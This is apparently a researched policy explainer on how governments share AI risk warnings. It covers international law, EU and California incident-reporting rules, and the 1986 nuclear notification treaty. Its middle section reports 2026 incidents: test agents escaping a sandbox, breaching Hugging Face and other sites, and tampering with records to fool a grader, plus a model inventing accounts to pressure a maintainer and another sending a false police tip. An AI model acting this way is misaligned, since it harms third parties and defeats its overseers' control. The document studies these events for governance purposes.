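# Voluntary sharing of AI risk warnings between governments

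## Warnings between governments and what sovereignty means for them

Governments share AI risk warnings voluntarily when one tells another that an AI system has caused serious harm, or may soon do so, without a binding rule requiring the warning or a penalty for staying silent. They can also share what they learned from handling such an event, and the tests and rules they use to prevent another. States have long exchanged warnings about reactor accidents, epidemics and failing banks, but the practice is new for AI and depends mostly on goodwill.

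A few companies in the United States, China and Europe develop the most capable general-purpose systems, known as frontier models, but people use them almost everywhere. Some of these systems now work as agents that run code, make purchases and operate other software with little supervision. The non-profit Partnership on AI points out in Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* that the harm agents do can easily cross borders because they act online. A government may therefore have to deal with damage from a system that a foreign company built and that only foreign officials know much about.

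### What governments can pass to each other

Suppose a company in one country is testing an AI agent, and the agent escapes its test environment and starts using stolen passwords on hospital servers in another country. If the first government tells the second, it has sent a risk warning. Governments whose networks or people could be harmed need that warning within hours. Even a brief warning helps if it covers which system is involved, what it does and how to recognise it on a network.

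A month later, the first government knows much more. It may have learned that cancelling the passwords stopped the agent but closing its cloud account did not, because the agent had opened another. Officials may have lost most of a day finding out whom to call. This response experience is at least as useful to governments that have not yet had such an incident as to those in the middle of one, and it stays useful for longer than a warning does. It is also more awkward to share, because an honest account includes the mistakes. If the passwords had not worked for the agent, the event would have been a near miss, meaning one that could have caused harm but did not. A near miss can teach much the same lessons, but a government has even less reason to report one.

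Governance tools are the test that might have caught the agent's behaviour before the company ran it, the form companies use to report such events, and the model rule that requires them to report. The governments that most need these tools cannot build them. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a policy paper from the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, notes that most developing countries have no dedicated AI regulator and cites a UN count of 118 countries that belong to none of the major international AI governance initiatives. He proposes voluntary cooperation on shared tests and common incident formats, with binding rules only for a few extreme risks, such as loss of control, where an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it.

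Governments give up the least when they share tools, because they keep the tools and need not reveal that anything went wrong. But a warning concerns a particular event, usually at a particular company, and may describe a weakness that someone else could exploit. Senders often want a say in who receives it next. Under a rule called originator control, a recipient may pass information on only with the sender's consent.

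### From a phone call to an enforced duty

A notification duty, the opposite of voluntary sharing, is a binding rule that a state or company must report a defined event, called the trigger, usually within a set time. There are several grades of obligation between a free choice and an enforceable duty, and most arrangements for AI are near the voluntary end.

The lowest grade is ad hoc contact, in which an official calls a counterpart abroad whom they happen to know. Nobody has promised anything, and the contact may end when either official changes jobs.

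A political pledge is a public promise that creates no legal obligation. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), traces an example from cybersecurity. In 2015, a UN group of government experts agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly let their territory be used for internationally wrongful acts by digital means. States can cite the norm against one another, but breaking it is not in itself unlawful.

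A memorandum is more specific. In it, two ministries or agencies write down what they will send each other, name a point of contact on each side and agree how to handle what they receive. Most memoranda are deliberately non-binding, and the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for codifying and developing international law, is now working out what that means. *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026), a report by the chair of the commission's drafting committee on the subject, describes a written agreement that "as such" creates no rights or obligations under international law. Government agencies as well as states can conclude one, so the definition can include agreements between safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI models. The words "as such" matter because a non-binding memorandum can still have indirect legal effects. For instance,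 it may produce binding effects under a participant's domestic law or influence how lawyers later interpret a treaty.

A treaty duty without penalties comes next. The best-known example is the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, under which a state that stays silent breaks the law but nobody fines it. An enforced duty adds someone who can punish silence. This is ordinary within a state, where a regulator can fine a company, but rare between states. The Partnership on AI lists international courts, countermeasures by the injured state, and a decision of the UN Security Council as the available means of enforcement, and adds that no central enforcer exists and that the Council is often paralysed.

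The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted that treaties would be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term, and that cooperation would start from non-binding agreements and declarations. Any multilateral proposal for AI warnings, including the Paris Declaration, involves choosing how binding the commitments will be. More binding commitments do not necessarily produce faster warnings. A memorandum that sets up a phone line staffed at night could well deliver a warning sooner than a treaty whose parties argue over whether the trigger has occurred.

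### What sovereignty protects

Sovereignty is a state's legal right to govern its territory and decide its own policy. For warnings, this right consists of a few practical freedoms.

Unless a government has accepted a duty to disclose an incident, it may keep the incident to itself, tell only its allies, or tell everyone late. It also controls investigations on its own soil, so foreign officials need its consent to enter a data centre, copy the logs or question the engineers. A government that receives a warning remains free to do nothing. It may think the warning is mistaken, or suspect a rival of trying to slow down its industry.

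A warning can weaken this last freedom by changing what the recipient counts as knowing. In 2021 the UN experts on cybersecurity explained that a state counts as knowing of an attack from its territory when it is aware of the attack or when someone has notified it in good faith. A government that hears from abroad that an agent is attacking hospitals from servers within its borders can therefore no longer claim ignorance, even if the norm that it should act is only voluntary. That is useful to the sender, but it may also give some governments a reason not to welcome warnings.

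Politicians usually mean something else by "sovereign AI". Stauffacher divides the slogan into control over data centres and cloud services, the ambition to train frontier models at home, and the right to set national rules for AI. Only the right to set national rules overlaps with the sovereignty at stake in a warning, since a country could rent all its computing power abroad, train no models, and still have the legal right to keep quiet about an incident. The ambition to train frontier models matters indirectly because, he argues, it feeds a competition that makes a country less willing to accept outside safety constraints. He considers owning the data centres largely compatible with cooperation.

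### The Corfu Channel judgment

The strongest legal basis for a duty to warn is *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), decided by the International Court of Justice. On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers, the Saumarez and the Volage, struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and sailors died. The court could not establish who had laid the mines, so the case depended on whether Albania had known about them.

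The judges held that control of territory does not by itself show that a state knew, or should have known, of every unlawful act within its borders. But because the victim can seldom collect evidence in another state's territory, the Court allowed it to rely on inference. Albania had watched the channel closely and had fired on foreign ships there. The nearest mines were only 500 metres from the shore, and laying them all would have taken at least two hours. Experts sent by the Court ran a blacked-out boat past a lookout post on a moonless night and found that observers could plainly see and hear it. The Court concluded that Albania must have known about the minelaying. Judge Zoričić disagreed and called the basis for this conclusion conjecture.

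Because Albania knew about the minefield, the Court found that it had a duty to notify shipping in general and to warn the approaching British warships directly. The Court considered how much time Albania had to do each. A general notice might have been impossible if the mines had been laid only the night before. But lookouts reported the warships at about one o'clock, almost two hours before the first explosion, which left enough time to signal them. Albania sent no signal, and the Court held it responsible by eleven votes to five.

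Albania's counsel had conceded that Albania would be responsible if it had known in time to give a warning, so the judges did not have to decide how far the duty to warn extends. They based the duty on elementary considerations of humanity, freedom of navigation, and every state's obligation not to knowingly let its territory be used for acts against the rights of others. Freedom of navigation has no obvious counterpart in AI, but the other two grounds apply more easily.

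In the same judgment, the Court defended sovereignty just as firmly. Three weeks after the explosions, the Royal Navy swept the channel against Albania's express wishes and found the minefield. Britain argued that it had to secure the evidence before anyone removed it. The Court unanimously ruled that the sweep violated Albanian sovereignty, remarking that a right to intervene in this way would in practice belong to the most powerful states. A suspicious neighbour may demand an explanation, and the territorial state cannot simply reply that it knows nothing. Up to a point, it must say what it has done to find out. The Court also gave secrecy some respect, declining to draw conclusions when Britain refused, on grounds of naval secrecy, to produce certain naval orders the Court had requested.

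### The 2001 articles and their exception for secrets

Half a century later, the International Law Commission (2001) developed the general idea into nineteen articles on preventing transboundary harm. The articles cover lawful activities that risk significant harm to people, property or the environment in another state. The risk may be a high probability of significant harm or a low probability of disaster, a definition that would cover many worries about frontier models. The state where the activity takes place must take all appropriate measures to prevent the harm. This is a duty of due diligence, so whether a state has met it depends on its effort rather than the result.

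Under the articles, states must prepare contingency plans, and the Commission's commentary adds that these plans require national points of contact and early warning systems. In an emergency, the state of origin must notify the states likely to be affected "without delay and by the most expeditious means", which, according to the commentary, means as soon as it learns of the emergency. Notification does not give those states a veto over the activity.

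Article 14 lets a state withhold information vital to its national security, along with industrial secrets and intellectual property. The state must still cooperate in good faith and provide as much information as it can, such as a general description of the risk and the expected harm. It is unclear how far this exception limits the emergency rule. The commentary links the exception to the articles on notice of risky activities, routine exchange of information and information for the public, but not to the one on emergencies. The wording of Article 14 has no such limit. On the commentary's reading, a state could invoke secrecy more easily over a near miss, which falls under routine exchange, than over an agent that is currently attacking a neighbour's hospitals.

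The articles are not a treaty. Pemmaraju (2023), who steered them through the Commission, recalls in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the UN General Assembly "took note" of them, and the United Nations' 2015 list, *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, shows no convention that grew out of them. They bind states only where they restate existing law. There is a good case that the basic duty of prevention does so, and the Commission cites the International Court of Justice in support. The case for the detailed procedures is weaker.

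### How far the law reaches AI

The 2001 articles are hard to apply to AI mainly because their first sentence limits them to harm that arises through an activity's "physical consequences". The Commission wanted to exclude the effects of monetary and social policy, so it required the activity to cause harm through the laws of nature, without a policy decision in between. An AI system that wrecks a chemical plant beside a border might meet that test. Stolen data or mass manipulation of voters probably would not, and an agent that shuts down hospital computers abroad falls somewhere in between. The Commission's own example is a weapons depot, where the articles cover the risk of an accidental explosion but not the risk that someone uses the weapons. By analogy, a model that malfunctions dangerously would be easier to bring under the articles than one that a criminal misuses.

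The law also has gaps on the sender's side. The articles place the emergency duty on the state of origin, and Corfu Channel concerned the state whose waters held the mines. Neither covers another government whose safety institute tests a foreign model and finds something alarming. With AI, it may also be unclear which state is the origin if a company develops a model in one country, runs it in a second and sells it to a user in a third.

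Coco and Dias (2024) argue in *'Handle with Care'* that international obligations apply to any technology, so the Corfu Channel principle already requires states to prevent and stop AI-enabled acts against other states' rights, including acts by private parties. They wrote the chapter in 2021, thinking more of disinformation and autonomous weapons than of runaway agents. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, go further and derive from the precautionary principle and the right to life a duty to regulate AI that might threaten human survival. Extending this to a duty to warn would take little further argument, though their own argument concerns regulation, and they admit that lawyers still dispute what the precautionary principle requires. The Partnership on AI says more cautiously that a duty of care over AI agents "arguably" exists, but states usually answer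 only for harm they could foresee, which is hard to establish when the system is unpredictable.

Much of this disagreement is about what a state must know before it has a duty to warn. Coco and Dias hold a state responsible for what it knows or should know. The 1949 judgment required proof of actual knowledge, though it accepted indirect proof, and the UN experts of 2021 said a state has no duty to monitor all digital activity on its territory. On the narrower reading, a government can avoid the duty to warn by not looking for risks. Oyarzábal (2026), a member of the Commission, wants it to examine the "ought to have known" standard more closely. His *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law* also observes that states should be expected to know more as technology improves. If that is right, a country with a well-equipped safety institute has less excuse for not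 knowing about a risk than one without.

The International Law Commission took up due diligence as a separate topic in 2025. In a lecture for the LCIL International Law Centre Podcast, the rapporteur for the topic, Penelope Ridings, described the central question as whether states have a general duty not to harm other states, or only a standard of care that attaches to particular duties. That question is not close to being settled. The consequences of a breach are also unclear because, as Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, the rules on responsibility and compensation for cross-border AI harm remain underdeveloped.

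A cautious government lawyer might therefore advise the government to assume it must warn another country if it actually knows that an AI system on its own territory is about to injure people or wreck property there, and there is time to give a warning. The lawyer might add that sharing information about near misses, suspicions, weaknesses in a model and lessons learned is almost entirely voluntary.

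### The six steps of a warning

Whatever its legal grade, a warning that does any good has to get through six steps:

1. Detect: someone notices the event and sees that it is dangerous.
2. Report inside the state: the news reaches an official who can speak to other governments.
3. Decide to tell: that official, or a minister, chooses to disclose it.
4. Transmit: the message reaches the right office abroad, in a form people there can use.
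5. Believe: the recipients take it seriously.
6. Act: they do something that reduces the harm.

In the Corfu Channel, the first two steps worked well enough. The lookouts saw the ships and told the coastal commander, and the Court found that the Albanian government knew about the mines. The failure came at the next step, the decision to warn the ships.

With AI, a warning can fail earlier, before it reaches any government, because a company is often the first to see the incident. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, for example, struck a private firm that runs a platform where developers publish AI models. According to *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, whether such news reaches an official depends on domestic reporting rules, which vary widely between jurisdictions. The paper also stresses that escalation has to come early enough for other countries to help contain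 the harm.

A warning is easier to believe when others can detect the event without help from the state where it happened. A minefield, for example, stays in place until someone sweeps the channel, so others can find it. An AI agent may leave traces only in the logs of the company that ran it, in which case the recipient has to rely mostly on the sender's word.

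## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and who was told

For nine days in July 2026, no government could have sent another an accurate warning about the break-in at Hugging Face, because nobody had worked out what had happened. Hugging Face could see the attack but did not know whose AI was behind it. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, had not noticed from its logs that an AI in its test was attacking another company.

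### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. It ran them as agents, with some of their usual safeguards off, in a sandbox of isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Agents stuck on those tasks began leaving each other messages, found a way onto the internet and went looking for the answers, which they guessed Hugging Face might have. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no human directed the attack, and most of it came from a research prototype that the company never meant to release.

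The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Who learned what |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI's security staff, who trace the activity to the hacking test. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
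| 5–7 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal server. It takes the server offline, reports the flaw to the software's maker and resumes testing. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, which has detected and stopped the intrusion, tells the public. It has also told law enforcement, but does not know which model was involved. |
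| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach affects OpenAI's data. |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to its own agents. The two companies compare stolen credentials and find that they match. |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public that its models were responsible. |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report. |

On 17 July the two companies were in contact about the same event, but neither knew it was the same one. If an official had phoned OpenAI that day to ask whether its models were involved, the company would probably have said no in good faith.

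OpenAI admits that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know about the message board in early July, or did not see why it mattered, although an internal team had seen agents using it in May. Outsiders cannot check much of this. OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate how the models behaved, but Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that their inquiry covered only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. They also agreed not to examine how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem.

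It is harder to establish which authorities knew. Hugging Face had made a complaint about an unknown attacker to law enforcement agencies it did not name. After OpenAI came forward, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw the complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities, but did not name them. In its technical report's account of the initial response, OpenAI lists lawyers, security consultants, the researchers and the affected companies, but no public authority. The only authority that several sources say OpenAI notified is the European Union's AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces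 the EU's rules on the most capable models. Those sources do not give the date of the notification.

### What the EU and California require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". *AI Act incident notification* explains that an incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly causes a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

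The Act does not define "undue delay" in days for these developers, but a voluntary code of practice does. Companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the Act. Its drafters also added serious cybersecurity breaches to the list of reportable events, as shown in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the relevant part of the code.

California's law, known as SB 53, uses the term "critical safety incident" and has four definitions of it. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, gives them as follows:

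- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), alters them or takes them without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. A catastrophic risk is one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
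- A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

| Rule | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack | 5 days |
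| EU code | Death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |

California's deadlines run from the discovery of the incident. Reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, though a company can send the 24-hour report to an appropriate police or safety agency instead. The EU code's deadlines run from when a company learns that its model was involved. OpenAI learned this on 20 July, so a company following the code would have had until 25 July to report, regardless of how many warning signs it had missed since May. The code also requires updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

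### Why OpenAI reported to Brussels and not to Sacramento

Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a California legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Nobody had died or been hurt, and the damage was far below a billion dollars, so the first three definitions did not apply.

The fourth definition does not require an injury. It is the only one that exempts evaluations, and it exempts only those designed to elicit deception, whereas OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. The exemption is therefore narrower than KQED and Mission Local suggest when they explain the outcome partly by saying that the law leaves out events during evaluations. Some of the models did try to hide their cheating by tampering with their own records. OpenAI says they were trying to fool the automated grader, that there was little sign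 of attempts to thwart human reviewers, and that the logs its monitors relied on were unaffected. The state would also have had to find that the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Snow's conclusion is defensible, but the exemption for evaluations is not enough to establish it.

Under the EU code, a serious cybersecurity breach is reportable in itself. It is less clear that the Act required the report, because the code is voluntary and the Act's own definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, write that the definition arguably excludes the hack, and that the Commission's guidance to the contrary is not binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that this incident was reportable but that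 future ones may not be. It is also unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identifies this as a question in the EU's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models.

Because the law is so unclear, companies have considerable choice about what to report. OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face break-in. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed the company had filed no formal report on another security incident, known as "RubyGems". The AI Office still knew about that incident and was in contact with OpenAI.

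The EU can at least ask for more information. Fischer and Presta report that the AI Office found OpenAI's disclosure on Hugging Face insufficient and opened an investigation. The office had gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August, after OpenAI's public announcement, and sent AI developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

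### The British test and the Philadelphia tip

Also in July, a government test caused an incident of this kind. The UK AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm had resulted. Anthropic published its own assessment the same month. The public had heard of such a case by 18 September, when a policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, mentioned an agent's attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

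Britain knew about this incident first-hand, without needing a company to report it. If the maintainer or the project's users were abroad, Britain was arguably in the same position as Albania in the Corfu Channel case, because it knew of a danger to other countries' nationals. There is no public sign that it formally warned another government.

The second case was smaller and took longer to surface. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, another Anthropic model, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website that collects information on unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). Anthropic told the public on 9 October, along with other cases in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some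 run by US government agencies.

The police had the evidence on their system from the first day, but it looked like any other worthless tip. Hugging Face noticed its intruder because the intruder was breaking things. When an agent does something a person might do, such as filling in a form, the victim may have no reason to look for an AI, in which case discovery depends on the company checking its logs.

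### What the US government gets to know

The US government may be unable to warn others about these incidents because it has little right to the facts, even though most of the companies involved are American. Fischer and Presta find that no federal law clearly requires companies to report when their agents break out.

An executive order of June 2026 deals with voluntary access to frontier models before their release. Officials can use this access to learn what a model is capable of, which is enough to give allies a general warning, for example that new models can break into well-defended systems. The access is much less useful for learning what a model has already done inside a company's network. OpenAI never intended to release the prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face, so access tied to a release might not have covered it. Companies can also decline to give access.

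Congress may change this. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan and four colleagues introduced on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The act's full name includes both independent evaluation and reporting. In late September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord that commits them to several layers of controls and audits. From the start of 2027, New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours, but Fischer and Presta note that both states use essentially California's definition, which no breakout so far has clearly met.

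SB 53 lets California share the reports it does receive with the federal government, the legislature, the governor and other state agencies, but not with foreign governments. Before sharing a report, the state must strongly consider trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. From 2027 it must also publish an annual summary of incidents, which other countries could read, but with the details anonymised and combined.

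The AI Office therefore has a stronger legal claim to incident reports from American companies than the US government has. The independent experts who drafted the EU code urged the office to use what it learns from companies to work closely with other jurisdictions, while respecting trade secrets and taking care over security. But the EU's confidentiality rules apply to what companies send, and the code does not oblige the office to warn anyone.

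The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among AI developers to share information about vulnerabilities, threats to their models and worrying capabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It is unclear how much developers use the agreement. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) favours getting "actionable information to the right sets of actors" in time. A rival company could well hear about a dangerous flaw before any government does, and governments can't warn each other about a flaw until one of them learns of it.

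### Proposals for wider reporting

In GovAI's September brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Zaheed Kara points out that the public learned of the recent incidents from researchers, government testers, the companies themselves and the firms they had breached. He takes this as a sign that the reporting rules have serious gaps. Even where reporting is compulsory, as in the EU, nobody has to commission an independent investigation or routinely share the lessons with other developers.

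Kara makes seven recommendations. Reporting should extend to near misses, and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Serious cases should get an independent investigation. Developers should have to preserve specified data, and it should be easier to trace an agent to whoever is running it. Governments should try safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly. Developers should have to plan their fixes, regulators should check that they carry them out, and the lessons should be shared with the whole industry.

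Better tracing would have helped most in July. Hugging Face had the attack under control by the 16th. If it had had a reliable way to identify the agents, it could have told OpenAI, and any government it chose, whose agents they were, which would have saved about four days.

The value of reporting near misses is less obvious. Under Kara's rules, OpenAI might have had to report the alert of 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. But its own staff reviewed that alert with full access to the logs and decided that the test could continue. An official reading a one-page form would probably not have judged it better. A stronger argument for such reports is that a regulator could compare them. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* says that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI. Three reports of agents escaping their sandboxes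 would have been hard to dismiss as one company's bad configuration, and a government that had them would have had a warning worth sharing with its allies before anyone was attacked.

One objection to making companies report more is that an office that receives hundreds of trivial reports may overlook a serious one. A spokesperson for California's emergency office told Mission Local that the law was not meant to force AI companies to report every cyber incident. The number of reports depends heavily on how an incident is defined. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents, but notes that no consensus definition of an AI incident had emerged by July 2025.

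Early reports are also often wrong. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes how Hugging Face expanded its first account on 27 July, then corrected the reported length of the attack and the description of the affected datasets. On 30 July it corrected what it had said about the role of third parties. A government that had forwarded the first version would have had to send corrections. The EU code deals with this reasonably well by accepting a first report with few details and requiring updates.

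The hardest objection to answer is that a company that must report every near miss it finds has a reason to look for fewer of them, and much of what is known about these incidents comes from companies searching their own logs. Safe harbours are meant to remove that reason, but they also make it harder to punish a careless company, and Kara proposes only to pilot them. On balance, the case for adding sandbox escapes to the list of reportable events looks good, since they are easy to define and apparently not common enough to overwhelm an office with reports. The case for a general duty to report near misses is weaker. OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53.

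### Whether any government warned another

None of Kara's recommendations concerns telling foreign governments. The published accounts of these incidents mention no formal warning from one government to another, whether about Hugging Face, the British test or the Philadelphia tip. Officials may have talked privately, as law enforcement agencies often do, but no known case from 2026 shows how a formal warning would work.

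When foreign authorities did find out, they learned from companies or the press. Reuters revealed in September that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in May. The clearest example is from Australia, where an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the Australian government, and then emailed a general public inbox. The company later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings before its internal investigation finished.

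A named point of contact in Canberra would have solved the inbox problem but not the month-long delay. During that month, the US government could have alerted Australia only if OpenAI had chosen to tell US officials first.

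## Nuclear accident notification after Chernobyl

Australia learned from OpenAI's eventual disclosure that an AI agent had breached its Medicare portal. In April 1986, Sweden discovered the Chernobyl accident before the Soviet government announced it, because fallout set off alarms at a Swedish power station. Five months later, states adopted a treaty that requires them to warn each other of such accidents.

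### How Sweden found out

The reactor exploded at 1:23 a.m. on Saturday 26 April, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reactor Fire Out, Atom Agency Says* (1986). By Sunday the wind had carried radioactive material over Scandinavia.

Finland had readings first but did not recognise their significance. *The Chernobyl Accident and the Reactions of Finnish Authorities* (Sipponen, 1988) describes how a research station's instrument went off the scale at 15:50 on Sunday and staff assumed it was broken. That evening, a military station at Kajaani recorded 0.07 to 0.1 milliroentgens an hour. Finnish agencies were supposed to alert each other at 0.07, but officials attributed the reading to melting snow because nearby stations showed nothing unusual. A civil service strike had also shut some measuring stations.

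On Monday morning, detectors at the Forsmark nuclear power station, about 150 kilometres north of Stockholm, picked up radiation on an employee's shoes. Kyiv Post's *The discovery* says the operations manager learned of this at half past seven. Staff found nothing wrong with the three reactors, but the ground outside was radioactive.

The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) describes the next few hours in Swedish time. The institute heard from Forsmark at about 10:00 and assembled its emergency team at 10:30. A research centre 200 kilometres down the coast soon reported abnormal readings too. At 12:15 the news reached the National Defence Research Institute, which analysed an air filter from Stockholm and found a mixture of radioactive substances that only a reactor accident would produce. Its daily wind calculations showed that the air had come from the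 western Soviet Union. By about 13:00 Swedish officials had a list of possible sites that included Chernobyl, though Jensen and Lindhe, in *Monitoring the fallout*, recall that they first suspected a much closer plant in Lithuania.

Sweden could do this so quickly because it had spent decades monitoring for nuclear weapons tests. The defence institute built its air filters to check compliance with test bans, and the radiation institute's 25 ground stations dated from the era of atmospheric tests.

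### What Moscow knew

Soviet leaders were badly informed at first. The National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019) includes the energy ministry's first report to the Politburo, which said that firefighters had put out the fire by 3:30 a.m. and that nobody needed to leave the nearby city. The leaders learned how serious the accident was only after senior officials flew to the site.

When the Politburo met on Monday, its members knew enough to warn other countries. Prime Minister Nikolai Ryzhkov said the cloud had reached Vilnius the day before, according to the National Security Archive's *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo* (1986). Mikhail Gorbachev wanted a quick statement. Andrei Gromyko suggested giving special information to friendly countries that bought Soviet reactors, and Gorbachev replied that the Soviet public should come first. Anatoly Dobrynin, a former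 ambassador to Washington, pointed out that the Americans would notice the cloud anyway. The Politburo ordered a press announcement, and its resolution did not mention foreign governments.

Soviet television broadcast the statement at nine that evening, almost 68 hours after the explosion. It said an accident had damaged a reactor, the injured were receiving help and a commission was at work (Christensen, 1986, *Soviets say reactor damaged in Ukraine nuclear accident*). It gave no radiation figures. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-affiliated body in Vienna that promotes and inspects civil nuclear power, heard from Moscow only late that day. Finnish ministries asked Soviet officials for more information on Tuesday and got little.

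The delay could have done more damage in Sweden if the accident had happened in June, when dairy cows would have grazed for two days before anyone there knew about it. Rain near Gävle brought down so much fallout that outdoor radiation rose to about a hundred times its usual level. But in April most dairy cows were still indoors and farmers could keep them there, so radioactive iodine in dairy milk stayed well below the limit.

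### The Convention article by article

The treaty is short. The table is based on the treaty text in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986).

| Article | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 | The trigger: an accident that releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and has caused or may cause a release across a border that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". It covers reactors "wherever located", fuel and waste facilities, transport and several uses of radioactive isotopes. |
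| 2 | The state must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and the states that the release may affect, giving the nature, time and, where appropriate, exact location of the accident. It must promptly follow with details that help them limit the harm. |
| 3 | States "may notify" other nuclear accidents. |
| 4 | The IAEA passes the notice to its members and other affected states, and the details to those that ask. |
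| 5 | The details include the facility, the known or assumed cause, the size and make-up of the release, the weather, monitoring results and protective measures. The state sends what it has and adds updates. |
| 6 | The state must answer follow-up questions promptly, as far as is reasonably practicable. |
| 7 | Every state names a point of contact that is available around the clock. |
| 8 | The IAEA helps a state without nuclear activities to plan radiation monitoring if its neighbour has a nuclear programme and is outside the treaty. |
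| 9–10 | States may make further arrangements with each other, and existing agreements continue to apply. |
| 11 | A dispute that lasts a year can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but states may opt out. |
| 12–17 | Entry into force, amendment, withdrawal and other formalities. |

The trigger contains no measurement, so the state where the accident happens judges whether the release could matter to other countries. "Forthwith" sets no deadline in hours. This is sensible when nobody knows at first how bad an accident is, but it makes delay hard to prove. The Soviet delegation said in 1986 that officials had not understood the scale of the accident or realised that fallout would leave the country. A government could offer the same explanation under the Convention, though it would have been a poor one by 27 April, when the cloud was over Vilnius.

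Under Article 5, recipients may use the details of an accident freely unless the sender gives them in confidence. This restriction applies only to the details, and the IAEA must still pass on the notice itself, so a government can protect information about a reactor without hiding the accident. Unlike the International Law Commission's articles of 2001, the Convention has no exception for national security.

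The notification rules are hard to enforce. The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (2002), a list of states' declarations, shows that the Soviet Union, the United States, China and France all opted out of compulsory dispute settlement. Uzbekistan did the same when it joined in 2025, according to *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database.

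### Why states agreed within months, and what they kept out

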